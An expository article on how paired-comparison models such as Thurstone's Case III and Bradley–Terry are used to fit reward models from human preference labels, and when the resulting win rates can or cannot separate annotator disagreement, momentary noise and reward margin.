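# When can paired comparison data separate annotator disagreement from reward magnitude?

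## What separates a contested response from a mildly better one?

Paired comparison measures qualities that have no natural unit, such as how good an essay is. A judge picks the better of two specimens, and a statistical model turns many such picks into positions on a scale. The psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out much of the theory in the 1920s. Developers of AI chatbots now use the method in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators choose between two responses to the same prompt. Developers use those choices to fit a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score, and then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly.

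*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged every pair. Leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference, it found that annotators chose opposite sides in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other.

The same split can come from wavering judgments or from disagreement between annotators. Suppose a thousand annotators judge two pairs of responses, and 600 choose the first response in each. In the mild pair, the first response is a little better and everyone's judgment wavers, so each annotator would pick it 60% of the time if shown the pair repeatedly. In the contested pair, 600 annotators would pick the first response every time and the other 400 would always pick the second. A developer with one label per person for each pair sees 600 against 400 in both cases.

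### Training on a 60 to 40 split

A reward model usually starts out as an ordinary language model. Developers remove its final layer, which predicts the next word, and attach one that outputs a single number, the reward r, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They also need a rule that connects rewards to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of a win is a logistic function of the difference in rewards:

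P(first beats second) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the annotators' choices more probable. The loss for one label is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the chosen response. Each label for the first response pushes the gap r₁ − r₂ up in proportion to the probability the model had given to the second, and each label for the second pushes it down by the same rule. If 60% of the labels are for the first response, the pushes cancel when its predicted probability is 0.60, which happens at a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

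A real reward model shares its parameters across many pairs, so no pair gets exactly the gap it would get alone, but the target is the same. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that minimizing this loss brings the model's preference probabilities as close as possible to those in the data. The calculation doesn't include the reason a probability is 0.60, so the mild pair and the contested pair have the same target gap of 0.41.

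Many developers train only on the majority's choice, so a 60 to 40 split gets the same label as a unanimous vote. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models assigned similar reward gaps to pairs on which annotators disagreed and pairs on which they agreed. Training on every individual label did not fix this.

### Thurstone's model

Thurstone's model describes each response with two numbers, a mean and a standard deviation, where Bradley–Terry uses one. An annotator places some value on each response, its latent utility, and picks the response with the higher value. That value varies from one judgment to the next, and *A Law of Comparative Judgment* calls the standard deviation of this variation the "discriminal dispersion". Here, a response's dispersion is the standard deviation of its latent utility over annotators and occasions, and the margin is the difference between the mean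 latent utilities of two responses. The margin is what people mean by reward magnitude.

Assume that latent utilities follow a bell curve and that the two responses vary independently. (Thurstone's general law also allows for correlation, and he simplified it through five cases.) The difference between the two utilities then follows a bell curve too. Its mean is the margin and its variance, the difference variance, is σ₁² + σ₂², where σ₁ and σ₂ are the dispersions. The first response wins whenever the difference is above zero, so

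P(first beats second) = Φ(margin / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

Bradley–Terry also assumes a latent utility. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) write it as the reward plus random noise whose shape and spread are the same for every response. Because the noise is fixed, the model can account for disagreement only by shrinking the gap between the two responses' rewards. A Gaussian reward model instead uses Thurstone's formula and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each response. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proposed a model of this kind in *Distributional Preference Learning*.

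When each response has its own dispersion, the win rate alone doesn't determine the margin. A 60% win rate only fixes the margin at about a quarter of the standard deviation of the difference, since Φ(0.25) ≈ 0.60. A margin of 0.36 with both dispersions at 1 gives this ratio (0.36/√2 ≈ 0.25), and so does a margin of 0.80 with dispersions of 3 and 1 (0.80/√10 ≈ 0.25). Annotators split 60 to 40 in both cases, even though the second margin is more than twice the first.

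Two differences in quality can be unequal even if judges notice them equally often. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (1927) showed this in response to makers of quality scales for handwriting and children's drawings, who assumed that such differences were equal. The paper imagines three specimens, A, B and C, with dispersions of 1, 1.5 and 2.25, where a larger dispersion means a more ambiguous specimen. B lies 1 unit above A, and C lies 1.5 units above B. Dividing each gap by the square root of the sum of the two squared dispersions gives 0.55 for both pairs. Judges would therefore prefer B to A 71% of the time, and C to B just as often, although the gap between B and C is 50% larger.

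Two specimens with the same mean can also win at different rates. Suppose A and B are easy to judge, and C has the same mean as B but a much larger dispersion. Thurstone estimated that B would beat A in perhaps 90 or 95% of judgments, and C would beat A in only 70 or 80%. Dispersions of 1, 1 and 3 for A, B and C, with a gap of 2.1 between the means, give 93% and 75%. Converting those two rates with the Bradley–Terry formula gives B a lead of 2.6 over A and C a lead of 1.1, although B and C have the same mean.

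Thurstone thought equal dispersions were probably a safe assumption for lifted weights, where the cylinders all look alike. He thought the assumption was unlikely to hold for English compositions, which chatbot responses resemble much more than they resemble weights.

### Identification and normalization

A quantity is identified when the probabilities of the observable answers, estimated from an unlimited sample, would determine it uniquely. *Quantifying Theory in Politics* (2023) defines this formally for a whole model, requiring that no two different parameter values produce the same distribution of data. To show that a quantity is not identified, one can find two settings that give it different values but give every observable answer the same probability. The margins of 0.36 and 0.80 above are both consistent with a win rate of 0.60, so one win rate does not identify the margin. Another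 million labels on the same pair would measure the win rate more precisely but would not help choose between the two margins.

Some failures of identification are harmless. Fang and colleagues point out that Thurstone's formula gives the same probabilities if one adds a constant to every mean, or multiplies every mean and every dispersion by the same positive number. For example, a margin of 3.6 with both dispersions at 10 gives the same probability as a margin of 0.36 with both at 1. Because the data cannot determine the origin or the unit, one fixes them by convention, which is called normalization. Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, defines it as selecting one representative from each class of equivalent parameter values.

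Gao uses temperature as an example. Warming from 1 to 11 degrees Celsius is a 1,000% increase in Celsius but a 3.6% increase in kelvin, because the percentage depends on where the scale puts its zero. In general, data can identify a quantity only if its value stays the same under every permissible change of origin and unit. The ratio of two dispersions meets this condition, but a reward of 0.80 does not.

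No normalization can reconcile the two accounts of the 60% win rate, because changing the units doesn't change the ratio between the dispersions. In the first account the dispersions are equal, and in the second one is three times the other. The accounts differ about how people respond to the text, and choosing between them requires further data or a further assumption.

### Three things called uncertainty

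Even a developer who knew the margin and both dispersions could not tell the contested pair from the mild one, because a group's dispersion combines two kinds of variation. Thurstone first defined dispersion for a single observer who judges the same specimens many times, then extended the law to groups in which each judge compares each pair once. For the single observer, all the variation is momentary noise, which is variation in one person's judgments from one occasion to the next. For a group, the dispersion also includes persistent disagreement, which is the differences between annotators that would remain if each of them judged the same pair many times.

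With the margin at 0.36 and both dispersions at 1, the variance of the difference is 2. If all of that variance is momentary noise, every annotator picks the first response 60% of the time, as in the mild pair. If all of it is persistent disagreement, 60% of annotators always pick the first response and 40% never do, as in the contested pair. Thurstone's formula contains only the total variance, so a 60 to 40 split leaves open both how large the margin is relative to the dispersions and how much of the dispersion persists.

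Real preference data probably contain plenty of persistent disagreement. Zhang and colleagues read samples of divergent pairs and attributed most of the disagreement to underspecified prompts and differences in stylistic taste. The preferred level of detail played a part in 38% of the cases from one dataset and 44% from the other. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the annotators had to choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. People plausibly have lasting differences over a choice like that. But the researchers inferred the causes from the texts and did not ask anyone the same question twice, so some of what looks like taste may be noise.

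Momentary noise is also sizable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, ten participants rejudged the same pairs after three days with their earlier answers hidden. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called a response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The 59% figure rests on only 29 judgments and counts a switch to "about the same" as a failure to agree, so it doesn't prove that slight preferences are random. Ratings of single responses can vary much more. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) report that one annotator scored an identical exchange, a "Hello" and a routine greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They picked this example from a set of inconsistent ratings, so it doesn't show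 how much a person's ratings usually vary.

The remaining kind of uncertainty is in the reward model, not the annotators, and comes from having too little data. Ten labels that split 6 to 4 are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 30% to 90%. Ten thousand labels that split 6,000 to 4,000 narrow the range to between 59% and 61%. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating this uncertainty, describes a common one in which developers train several small scoring layers on top of the same language model, then use the average of their scores as the reward and the standard deviation as the measure of uncertainty.

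Together, the scoring layers give a score with a standard deviation, as a Gaussian reward model does, but the two standard deviations behave differently as data accumulate. With enough labels, the scoring layers should come to agree, on contested pairs as much as on pairs where one response is mildly better. Siththaranjan and colleagues aim to estimate the spread caused by differences among the people and circumstances behind the labels, which they note may remain even with infinite data.

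### Average, personalize, ask again or abstain

Developers should handle each source of uncertainty differently. If the annotators waver around a shared view, averaging their labels recovers it. If they hold lasting, opposed views, the average may describe nobody, and it can make sense to give each user the kind of response that user prefers. If the model has seen too few labels, the developer should collect more. If the prompt is too vague for anyone to have a real preference, it may be better for the chatbot to ask what the user meant, or for the reward model not to pick a winner.

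Averaging across annotators works when their errors fall evenly on both sides, and they may not. In a dataset of harm ratings on a 100-point scale, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the annotators rated content about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of the prompts. No annotator in that dataset saw the same prompt twice, so the researchers measured consistency by comparing ratings of similar prompts, and some of the inconsistency may reflect real differences between the prompts. Still, adding more annotators of the same kind would not remove a bias that many of them share.

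Persistent disagreement does not always call for personalization. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both will answer consistently however many times they are asked, and the way to resolve their disagreement is to clarify the instructions.

Collecting more labels on a contested pair can waste money. The survey by Liu and colleagues shows that, under the Bradley–Terry model, the information a label carries about the rewards is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the win probability. A pair with a 60 to 40 split scores 0.24, close to the maximum of 0.25. A developer who spends the labelling budget by that criterion alone will keep returning to contested pairs, where each new annotator merely joins one side or the other.

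The best option depends on which situation one is in, and Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous labels, which nobody can link to other labels by the same annotator, cannot identify the situation. Their proof does not assume a bell curve or any other formula for utilities. They code a choice of the first response as +1 and of the second as −1, and measure persistent disagreement as the variance, across annotators, of each person's average answer. When 60% of the labels favour the first response, that variance can be anything from 0, as in the mild pair, to 0.96, as in the contested pair.

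Their model also allows for the possibility that only 20% of the annotators prefer the first response, while the other 80% have no preference and pick at random because they have to give an answer. Half of that 80% will choose the first response by chance, so the total is again 60%.

If two situations produce the same win rate, no statistical test on the anonymous labels can distinguish them, and any test will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two. Saravanan and colleagues simulated pairs with matching win rates, some of which called for averaging, some for personalizing, and some for a further question or an abstention. A rule that used only the anonymous labels chose the right action about as often as random guessing would. Its accuracy improved only when the simulation added other kinds of feedback, such as two judgments of the same pair by the same person.

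## How can win rates reveal how much a response divides people?

Asking the same person twice can help explain a 60 to 40 split. A developer can also leave the annotators anonymous and compare each response with several others, some weak and some strong. If Thurstone's model holds, the win rate of a response with a large dispersion falls slowly as its opponents improve, so the win rates together can determine both the dispersions and the margins.

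This method recovers only the total dispersion. A response with a large value may be contested, but other evidence is needed to show that the disagreement persists.

### From Case I to Case V

Thurstone wrote the general law as

margin = z × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here z is the z-value of the win rate, the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. A win rate of 0.60 has a z-value of about 0.25. The correlation between the two latent utilities in a single judgment is r. The five cases apply this equation under different assumptions.

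Case I applies Thurstone's equation to one observer who judges every pair many times. If each pair had its own correlation, each new win rate would add another unknown, so Thurstone assumed the same correlation, r, for every pair. Case II applies the equation to a group whose members judge each pair once, and assumes that the values they place on a specimen follow a bell curve.

Case III sets the correlation r to zero and lets each response have its own dispersion, which gives the win probability used so far, Φ(margin / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)). Thurstone thought it was safe to assume zero correlation for complex specimens such as handwriting. If utilities may be correlated, however, other combinations of variances and correlations give exactly the same win rates, as Tsai notes in *Remarks on the Identifiability of Thurstonian Ranking Models*.

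Case IV also assumes that the dispersions differ only moderately, preferably by 10 to 50%. The square root is then close to 0.707 × (σ₁ + σ₂), which makes the equations linear and much easier to solve by hand. The approximation is 2% too low for dispersions of 1 and 1.5, and 11% too low for dispersions of 1 and 3.

Case V assumes that all the dispersions are equal. With that common dispersion as the unit, the margin is 1.414 times the z-value. Thurstone warned against making this assumption without an experimental test, but it is still common. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), for example, models the preferences of language models with every dispersion fixed at 1. Bradley–Terry reward models make the same assumption, but use a logistic curve instead of a normal one.

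### Changing the opponent

Take three reference responses with means of −2, 0 and 2 and dispersions of 1, and suppose a developer already knows these values. Two new responses, X and Y, both beat the middle reference 60% of the time. X has a mean of 0.8 and a dispersion of 3. Y has a mean of 0.36 and a dispersion of 1. Case III gives these win rates:

| Opponent | X wins | X's z-value | Y wins | Y's z-value |
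|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (mean −2) | 81% | 0.89 | 95% | 1.67 |
| Middle (mean 0) | 60% | 0.25 | 60% | 0.25 |
| Strong (mean 2) | 35% | −0.38 | 12% | −1.16 |

X loses to the weak reference nearly four times as often as Y does, and beats the strong one nearly three times as often. Annotators value X so differently that some prefer the weak reference to it and others prefer it to the strong one, while almost all of them place Y between the two references.

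The z-value falls linearly as the reference's mean rises, by 1/√(σ² + 1) per unit, where σ is the new response's dispersion and 1 is the reference's variance. The drop is 0.32 per unit for X and 0.71 for Y.

A developer who knows only the win rates can work backwards. X's win rates of 81% and 35% have z-values of about 0.88 and −0.39, a fall of about 1.26 over four units. Dividing 4 by 1.26 gives a standard deviation of about 3.2 for the difference, so the difference variance is about 10. Subtracting the reference's variance of 1 leaves 9, so X's dispersion is 3. The 60% win rate against the middle reference then gives a margin of 0.25 × 3.2, or 0.8.

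Case V cannot fit all three of X's results. If X had a dispersion of 1, its result against the weak reference would imply a mean of −0.75, its result against the middle one 0.36, and its result against the strong one 1.46. Y's three results all imply 0.36. A model with one number per response has to give X a value somewhere between −0.75 and 1.46, and that value depends on which opponents X was compared with.

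Fifty judgments against the weak reference would usually be enough to tell whether a response was X or Y, but judgments against the middle one would not help, no matter how many there were.

### Thurstone's 1932 study

Thurstone tried this on social attitudes in *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* (1932). He gave 250 pupils at a Chicago high school a questionnaire that paired each of 13 national and ethnic groups with every other, making 78 pairs. For each pair, the pupils underlined the group they would rather associate with, and they had to choose even if they could only guess. For example, they chose Canadians over Hollanders 89.8% of the time, which corresponds to a z-value of 1.27.

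He first fitted Case V, which put Canadians at 0.97 and Spaniards at −0.35 on a scale with the average group at zero. Dividing the difference of 1.32 by √2 gives a z-value of 0.935, which predicts a win rate of 82.5% for the Canadians. The actual rate was 79.9%. Over all 78 pairs, the predictions missed by an average of 3.55 percentage points.

Under Case V, any two groups' z-values against the same opponents should differ by a constant, so plotting one set against the other should give a straight line with a slope of 1. The best-fitting lines in Thurstone's plots had other slopes, and he suspected that unequal dispersions were largely responsible.

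Thurstone estimated the dispersions from the spread of each group's z-values. In the example above, X's z-values lie within 1.3 of each other, while Y's span 2.8, because a large dispersion pulls every win rate towards 50%. He used the linear approximation from Case IV and assumed each opponent had the average dispersion. With that average as the unit, the standard deviation of a group's z-values is inversely proportional to 1 plus its dispersion. The constant of proportionality was 0.985. The z-values for the English had a standard deviation of 0.426, so their dispersion was 0.985/0.426 − 1, or about 1.31.

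The shortcut is rough. It estimates X's dispersion at about 3.5 times Y's, when the true figure is 3. It would give a negative dispersion to any group whose z-values had a standard deviation above 0.985. Thurstone called the results approximate and wrote that their probable errors were "undoubtedly large".

With these dispersions, Case III missed the observed win rates by 0.0249 on average, 30% less than Case V. But Case III also had 12 more free parameters, and extra parameters tend to improve a fit even when they correspond to nothing real. Case V fits 12 means once the origin is fixed, and Case III adds 13 dispersions, minus one for fixing the unit.

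A crude correction for the number of parameters, k, is to divide each error by the square root of (78 − k)/78, where 78 is the number of win rates. The errors become 0.039 for Case V and 0.030 for Case III, so most of the improvement remains. With 250 pupils, sampling error alone makes an observed win rate near 80% differ from the true one by about 0.02 on average. Case III's error is not far above that, while Case V's is well above it, so Case V probably did fail on these data.

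Jews had the largest estimated dispersion and the largest average error under Case V, 0.058, compared with 0.022 for Germans, the smallest. Thurstone concluded that the pupils' attitudes probably varied more towards Jews than towards any other group. That seems likely, since prejudice tends to last. But each pupil judged each pair only once, so some of the variation may have been momentary noise.

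### Counting equations

A set of n responses has n means and n dispersions. Thurstone set one specimen's mean to zero and used its dispersion as the unit, which leaves 2n − 2 unknowns. Comparing every pair gives n(n − 1)/2 win rates, each of which supplies one equation. Two or three responses give fewer equations than unknowns. Four give six equations for six unknowns, so four is the smallest number that could work. With 13 groups there are 24 unknowns and 78 win rates. Thurstone gave this count under Case IV, but Case III has the same unknowns.

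Three responses are too few to determine how much each one divides people, even with perfect data. Suppose B beats A 76% of the time, C beats B 76% of the time and C beats A 92% of the time. These rates fit means of 0, 1 and 2 with dispersions of 1, but they also fit means of 0, 1.58 and 3.87 with dispersions of 1, 2 and 2.55. C is no more divisive than A in the first fit but has about two and a half times A's dispersion in the second.

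Having enough equations does not guarantee a solution, because some may be uninformative or redundant. If all the means are equal, every margin is zero and every win rate is 50% whatever the dispersions are, so even the 4,950 win rates from a hundred such responses would give no information about the dispersions.

Adding references helps separate a response's mean from its dispersion only if the references differ in quality. If a developer compares X with ten references that all have a mean of 0 and a dispersion of 1, all ten win rates are the same, say 60%, and together they reveal no more about X than one would.

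Dispersions that rise steadily with quality are also hard to detect. The three specimens in Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* had dispersions of 1, 1.5 and 2.25, with gaps of 1 and 1.5 between their means. If a fourth continued the pattern, with a dispersion of 3.375 and a mean 2.25 above the third, each specimen would beat the one just below it 71% of the time, the one two places below 85% and the one three places below 91%.

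Four responses with equal dispersions and gaps of 0.7 between neighbours would give win rates of 69%, 84% and 93% for responses one, two and three places apart. These differ from the other set of win rates by at most about two percentage points, even though the largest dispersion in that set is more than three times the smallest. Four responses are enough in theory to tell the two accounts apart here, but doing so in practice would take many hundreds of judgments per pair.

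Stretching the upper part of the scale increases the gaps and dispersions there together, so their ratios barely change. X is easier to detect because its dispersion is out of line with those of references both above and below it.

### Why close contests are uninformative

The equal-means failure also affects real data in a milder form. When two responses are nearly equal in quality, their win rate stays close to 50% whatever their dispersions, so each judgment reveals little about those dispersions.

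The small effect of the spread in utilities on the win rate can be calculated exactly. If the means are known and s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two utilities, the win probability is p = Φ(z), with z = margin/s. The rate of change of p with respect to log s is −zφ(z), where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z. A 1% increase in s therefore shrinks z by about 1% and changes p by about −0.01zφ(z).

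The Fisher information, a standard measure of how much one observation tells a statistician about a parameter, is for a two-way choice the square of that rate divided by the variance of the answer, p(1 − p). One judgment therefore carries this much information about log s:

z²φ(z)² / (p(1 − p))

At p = 0.50, z is zero and so is the information about s. As the contest becomes more lopsided, z² grows and the information rises, until upsets are so rare that a further change in s hardly alters the win rate and the information falls again. The last column below shows how many judgments it takes to estimate s with a standard error of about 10%.

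| Win rate | Information per judgment | Judgments needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |
| 60% | 0.04 | 2,500 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 410 |
| 94% | 0.61 | 160 |
| 99% | 0.39 | 260 |

The peak is near p = 0.94, where a judgment carries about 15 times as much information as at p = 0.60.

A win rate of 94% requires a margin of nearly 1.6 times s. For Y that is 2.2 units, so the weak reference, 2.36 units below it, is close to ideal. For X it is 5 units, and none of the references is far enough away. Measuring the dispersion of a divisive response therefore requires comparing it with much better or much worse responses. It also helps if the opponent's dispersion is small, because s combines the two. X's variance makes up 90% of the difference variance when X is compared with a reference, while Y's makes up only half.

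The developer doesn't know the new response's mean either and has to estimate it from the same judgments. With 100 judgments against the weak reference and 100 against the strong one, the 95% interval for dispersion would run from about 2.2 to 4.4 for X and from about 0.65 to 1.4 for Y. These 200 well-chosen judgments would normally show that X has the larger dispersion, but not how much larger it is.

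Win rates in lopsided contests are sensitive to careless answers and to the shape of the bell curve's tails. If 4% of the answers were random clicks, Y's win rate against the weak reference would drop from 95% to 93%. A developer who knew Y's mean but didn't correct for the random clicks would estimate Y's dispersion at 1.2.

Close pairs, by contrast, are best for estimating the means. The information one judgment carries about the z-value is φ(z)²/(p(1 − p)), which is highest at a win rate of p = 0.50. Thurstone proposed weighting the equations in this way because a win rate of 0.99 gives a much less reliable z-value than a win rate of 0.55. A developer who selects close pairs to make the most of a labelling budget will estimate the means efficiently but learn very little about the dispersions.

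### Fitting Case III since 1932

*A Solution for Case III of the Law of Comparative Judgment* (Burros and Gibson, 1954) kept the general approach of Thurstone's solution for Case IV but dropped his assumption that the dispersions are roughly equal. *Parameter Estimation for the Thurstone Case III Model* (MacKay and Chaiy, 1982) compared three estimation criteria by simulation, generating judgments from known means and dispersions and checking how well each criterion recovered them. The criteria differed significantly, so the choice of criterion can affect the estimates even when the model is correct.

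Researchers now fit Case III to the choices of language models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty. They gave each outcome its own mean and variance. Because they sampled each model's answers repeatedly, a large variance means that one model's choices are unstable, not that people disagree. This resembles Thurstone's case of a single observer.

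Their procedure for choosing pairs shows the conflict between learning means and learning dispersions. After a first round of random pairs, it selects pairs with close estimated means whose outcomes have had few previous comparisons. This achieved the aim of predicting preferences better than random sampling did with the same number of queries. But it concentrates the queries on pairs that carry the least information about the variances. Much of the data's information about dispersion must therefore come from the random pairs in the first round and those added when no close pairs remain.

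Comparing every pair avoids this problem. Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, wrote 144 teaching scenarios and asked GPT-5.1 to choose between the scenarios in every pair ten times. Case III has 286 unknowns for 144 scenarios, and this design produces 10,296 win rates. Each rate is coarse because it comes from ten answers, but every scenario is compared with 143 others of varying quality.

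The fitted model predicted GPT-5.1's preferred option in 93% of the pairs, but this accuracy is evidence only about the means. In Case III, the response with the higher mean always has a win probability above 50%, so changing the dispersions never changes the predicted winner. Testing whether the dispersions are useful would require comparing the predicted win rates with the observed ones, as Thurstone did, preferably on pairs left out of the fitting.

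### Broken transitivity

Unequal dispersions can show up in the win rates before anyone fits a model. X beats the middle reference 60% of the time, and the middle reference beats the weak one 92% of the time, but X beats the weak one only 81% of the time. If win rates depended only on the means, X would beat the weak reference at least 92% of the time, because its mean would be further above the weak reference's than the middle reference's is.

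These rates violate strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time each, A's win rate against C is at least as high as the higher of those two rates. Case V and the Bradley–Terry model both imply this condition, so no assignment of rewards in either model can reproduce 60%, 92% and 81%. Y's rates of 60%, 92% and 95% satisfy the condition.

Case III implies a weaker condition, moderate stochastic transitivity. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A's win rate against C must exceed the lower of those two win rates, unless all three are equal. The core of the proof comes from Henry Halff's 1976 study of models in which the win rate depends on the margin divided by a distance between the two options. In Case III that distance is √(σ₁² + σ₂²), the standard deviation of the difference.

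Suppose A's margin over B and B's margin over C are each at least z times the corresponding distance. A's margin over C is the sum of the two margins, so it is at least z times the sum of the two distances. By the triangle inequality, the distance from A to C is no more than that sum, so A's margin over C is also at least z times the distance between them.

*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) proves the converse, that any win rates satisfying moderate transitivity fit some model of Halff's kind. The paper also shows how restrictive the condition is. With three options ranked from best to worst, it allows four of the six possible orderings of the win rates. With five options, it allows fewer than one in 17 of the orderings that would be possible if the only requirement were that the ranking have no cycles. Violating moderate transitivity would rule out Case III, but satisfying it doesn't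 confirm Case III, which is only one member of Halff's family.

He and Natenzon proved that a violation of strong transitivity also shows which of two distances is larger. The middle reference beats the weak one more often than X does, although X has the higher mean. The distance between X and the weak reference must therefore be larger than the distance between the middle and weak references. Under Case III, the weak reference contributes the same variance to both distances, so X must have a larger dispersion than the middle reference. The argument doesn't require estimating any mean or assuming a normal distribution.

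However, the absence of a violation is only weak evidence that dispersions are equal. The four specimens with steadily rising dispersions satisfy strong transitivity, with win rates of 71%, 85% and 91%. Small samples can also produce violations by chance. The gap between 81% and 92% is more than three and a half standard errors with 250 judgments per pair, but about one with 20.

Violations are common in experiments. He and Natenzon describe an experiment in which female túngara frogs chose between recorded male calls. Call B beat call A in 63% of trials and A beat C in 84%, but B beat C in only 69%. Under Case III, this means call B has a larger dispersion than call A.

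It can be wrong to attribute a win rate closer to 50% to a larger dispersion. Tversky and Russo asked prison inmates in Michigan which of two rectangles had the larger area. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which had equal areas. Inmates picked it 85% of the time against the one with a similar shape and 67% of the time against the one with a different shape. Under Thurstone's Case III, the only explanation is that the differently shaped rectangle has a larger dispersion. A more natural explanation is that similar shapes are easier to compare, which in Thurstone's terms means that their utilities are correlated.

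A fourth rectangle, slightly larger than the others and shaped like the odd one, would help show whether similarity matters. If it does, inmates would judge the new rectangle more accurately against the odd one than against the one they had found easy before. Case III cannot account for that reversal because it gives each rectangle a single dispersion. Developers could run the same check on chatbot responses by testing whether the ranking of two responses' dispersions stays the same when they are compared with responses written in different styles.

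Even when unequal dispersions are the right explanation, a violation doesn't show whether the disagreement lasts. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) gives an example from an experiment on snacks. KitKat beat M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's beat fruit snacks 58% of the time, but KitKat beat fruit snacks only 61% of the time. Under Case III, fruit snacks have a larger dispersion than M&M's.

Si shows that people with fixed tastes could produce these rates. For example, 39% might always rank fruit snacks first, 58% might always rank them last, and the remaining 3% might always rank them between the two chocolates. The same rates could also come from people who all find it hard to compare fruit with chocolate and waver each time.

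Si developed a test of whether pooled win rates could come from some mixture of people who each satisfy strong transitivity. Fixed differences between people explained the violations well in the snack experiment and in another on image similarity, without assuming that some pairs were harder to compare than others. The test can reject that explanation. For example, no such mixture fits if A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time and A beats C only 60% of the time. Case III doesn't fit either, because 60% is below both of the other rates.

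## Which quantities are fixed by convention, and what do the conventions hide?

Case III can recover dispersions from win rates only because it assumes that the values an annotator places on two responses vary independently. Without that assumption, many sets of dispersions fit the same data, and researchers have to pick one by convention. That choice can matter much more than choosing an origin or a unit.

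### One origin and one unit

Changing the origin or the unit leaves every win rate the same. Thurstone gave one response a mean of zero, but researchers often make the means add up to zero instead. The model in *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) has the same free origin and unit, even though it leaves the shape of the random noise unspecified.

Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, notes that two people can make identical choices even if one likes every item and the other dislikes them all. Comparisons therefore don't determine a zero point for each annotator or for the scale as a whole.

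### Dropping independence

Thurstone gave two reasons why the utilities of two specimens might be correlated. A judge in a generous mood will see more merit than usual in both, which makes the correlation positive. Contrast makes it negative, because an unusually fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse. In a group, lasting tastes also produce correlation, because someone who likes detail will tend to value all the long responses more than other people do.

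Covariance measures this tendency, and equals the correlation times the two dispersions. Write σᵢᵢ for the variance of response i's utility, which is its dispersion squared, and σᵢⱼ for the covariance of responses i and j. Together these numbers form the covariance matrix, Σ. The difference variance is then

s²ᵢⱼ = σᵢᵢ + σⱼⱼ − 2σᵢⱼ

Comparisons depend on Σ only through these difference variances. We can choose any number dᵢ for each response, add 2dᵢ to its variance and add dᵢ + dⱼ to each covariance without changing anything observable, because the variances raise s²ᵢⱼ by 2dᵢ + 2dⱼ and the covariance lowers it by the same amount. In matrix notation, Σ and Σ + d1′ + 1d′ fit equally well, where d is the column of the dᵢ, 1 is a column of ones and the prime turns a column into a row. The only restriction is that the new matrix must be a valid covariance matrix, meaning that no weighted sum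 of the utilities has a negative variance.

For example, take three responses with independent utilities and variances of 1, 1 and 4, and let d be 1, 1 and −0.5:

| | Independent version | Equal-variance version |
|---|---|---|
| Variances of responses 1, 2 and 3 | 1, 1, 4 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Covariance of 1 and 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Covariance of 3 with 1 or 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Difference variance of 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 |
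| Difference variance of 3 and 1, or 3 and 2 | 5 | 5 |

In the independent version, response 3 has twice the dispersion of the others, so people appear to disagree about it more. In the equal-variance version, people disagree equally about all three responses, but response 3 is less correlated with the others (0.17, compared with 0.67 between responses 1 and 2).

A simpler case shows why comparisons can't identify which responses annotators disagree about. Suppose half the annotators value three responses at 0, 0 and 2, and the other half value them at 0, 0 and −2. They disagree only about response 3. Now subtract 2 from each of the first half's values and add 2 to each of the second half's. The values become −2, −2 and 0 for the first half and 2, 2 and 0 for the second. The annotators now agree about response 3 and disagree about the other two, but each person's preferences are the same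 and just as strong. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that adding the same random amount to all of a person's utilities never changes their choice.

### Tsai's equivalence classes

Tsai addressed this problem by grouping covariance matrices into equivalence classes whose members no amount of ranking data can tell apart, and worked out the full classes for Case III and Case V. *Remarks on the Identifiability of Thurstonian Paired Comparison Models Under Multiple Judgment* (Tsai, 2003) does the same for paired comparisons in which the same judges compare every pair. Two matrices belong to the same class if one equals c times the other plus d1′ + 1d′, where c is positive. The constant c changes the unit, so the means must also be multiplied by √c.

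So a good fit to Case V does not show that dispersions are equal or utilities independent. In an example from Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt (2005), *Structural Equation Modeling of Paired-Comparison and Ranking Data*, 57 Spanish psychology students ranked four career areas. Case V fitted the rankings adequately. But with c = 2 and a suitable d, the researchers obtained another covariance matrix that fits exactly as well, in which every pair of areas is correlated and industrial psychology has twice the variance of academic psychology. They concluded that the rankings were consistent with independent preferences but did not establish independence.

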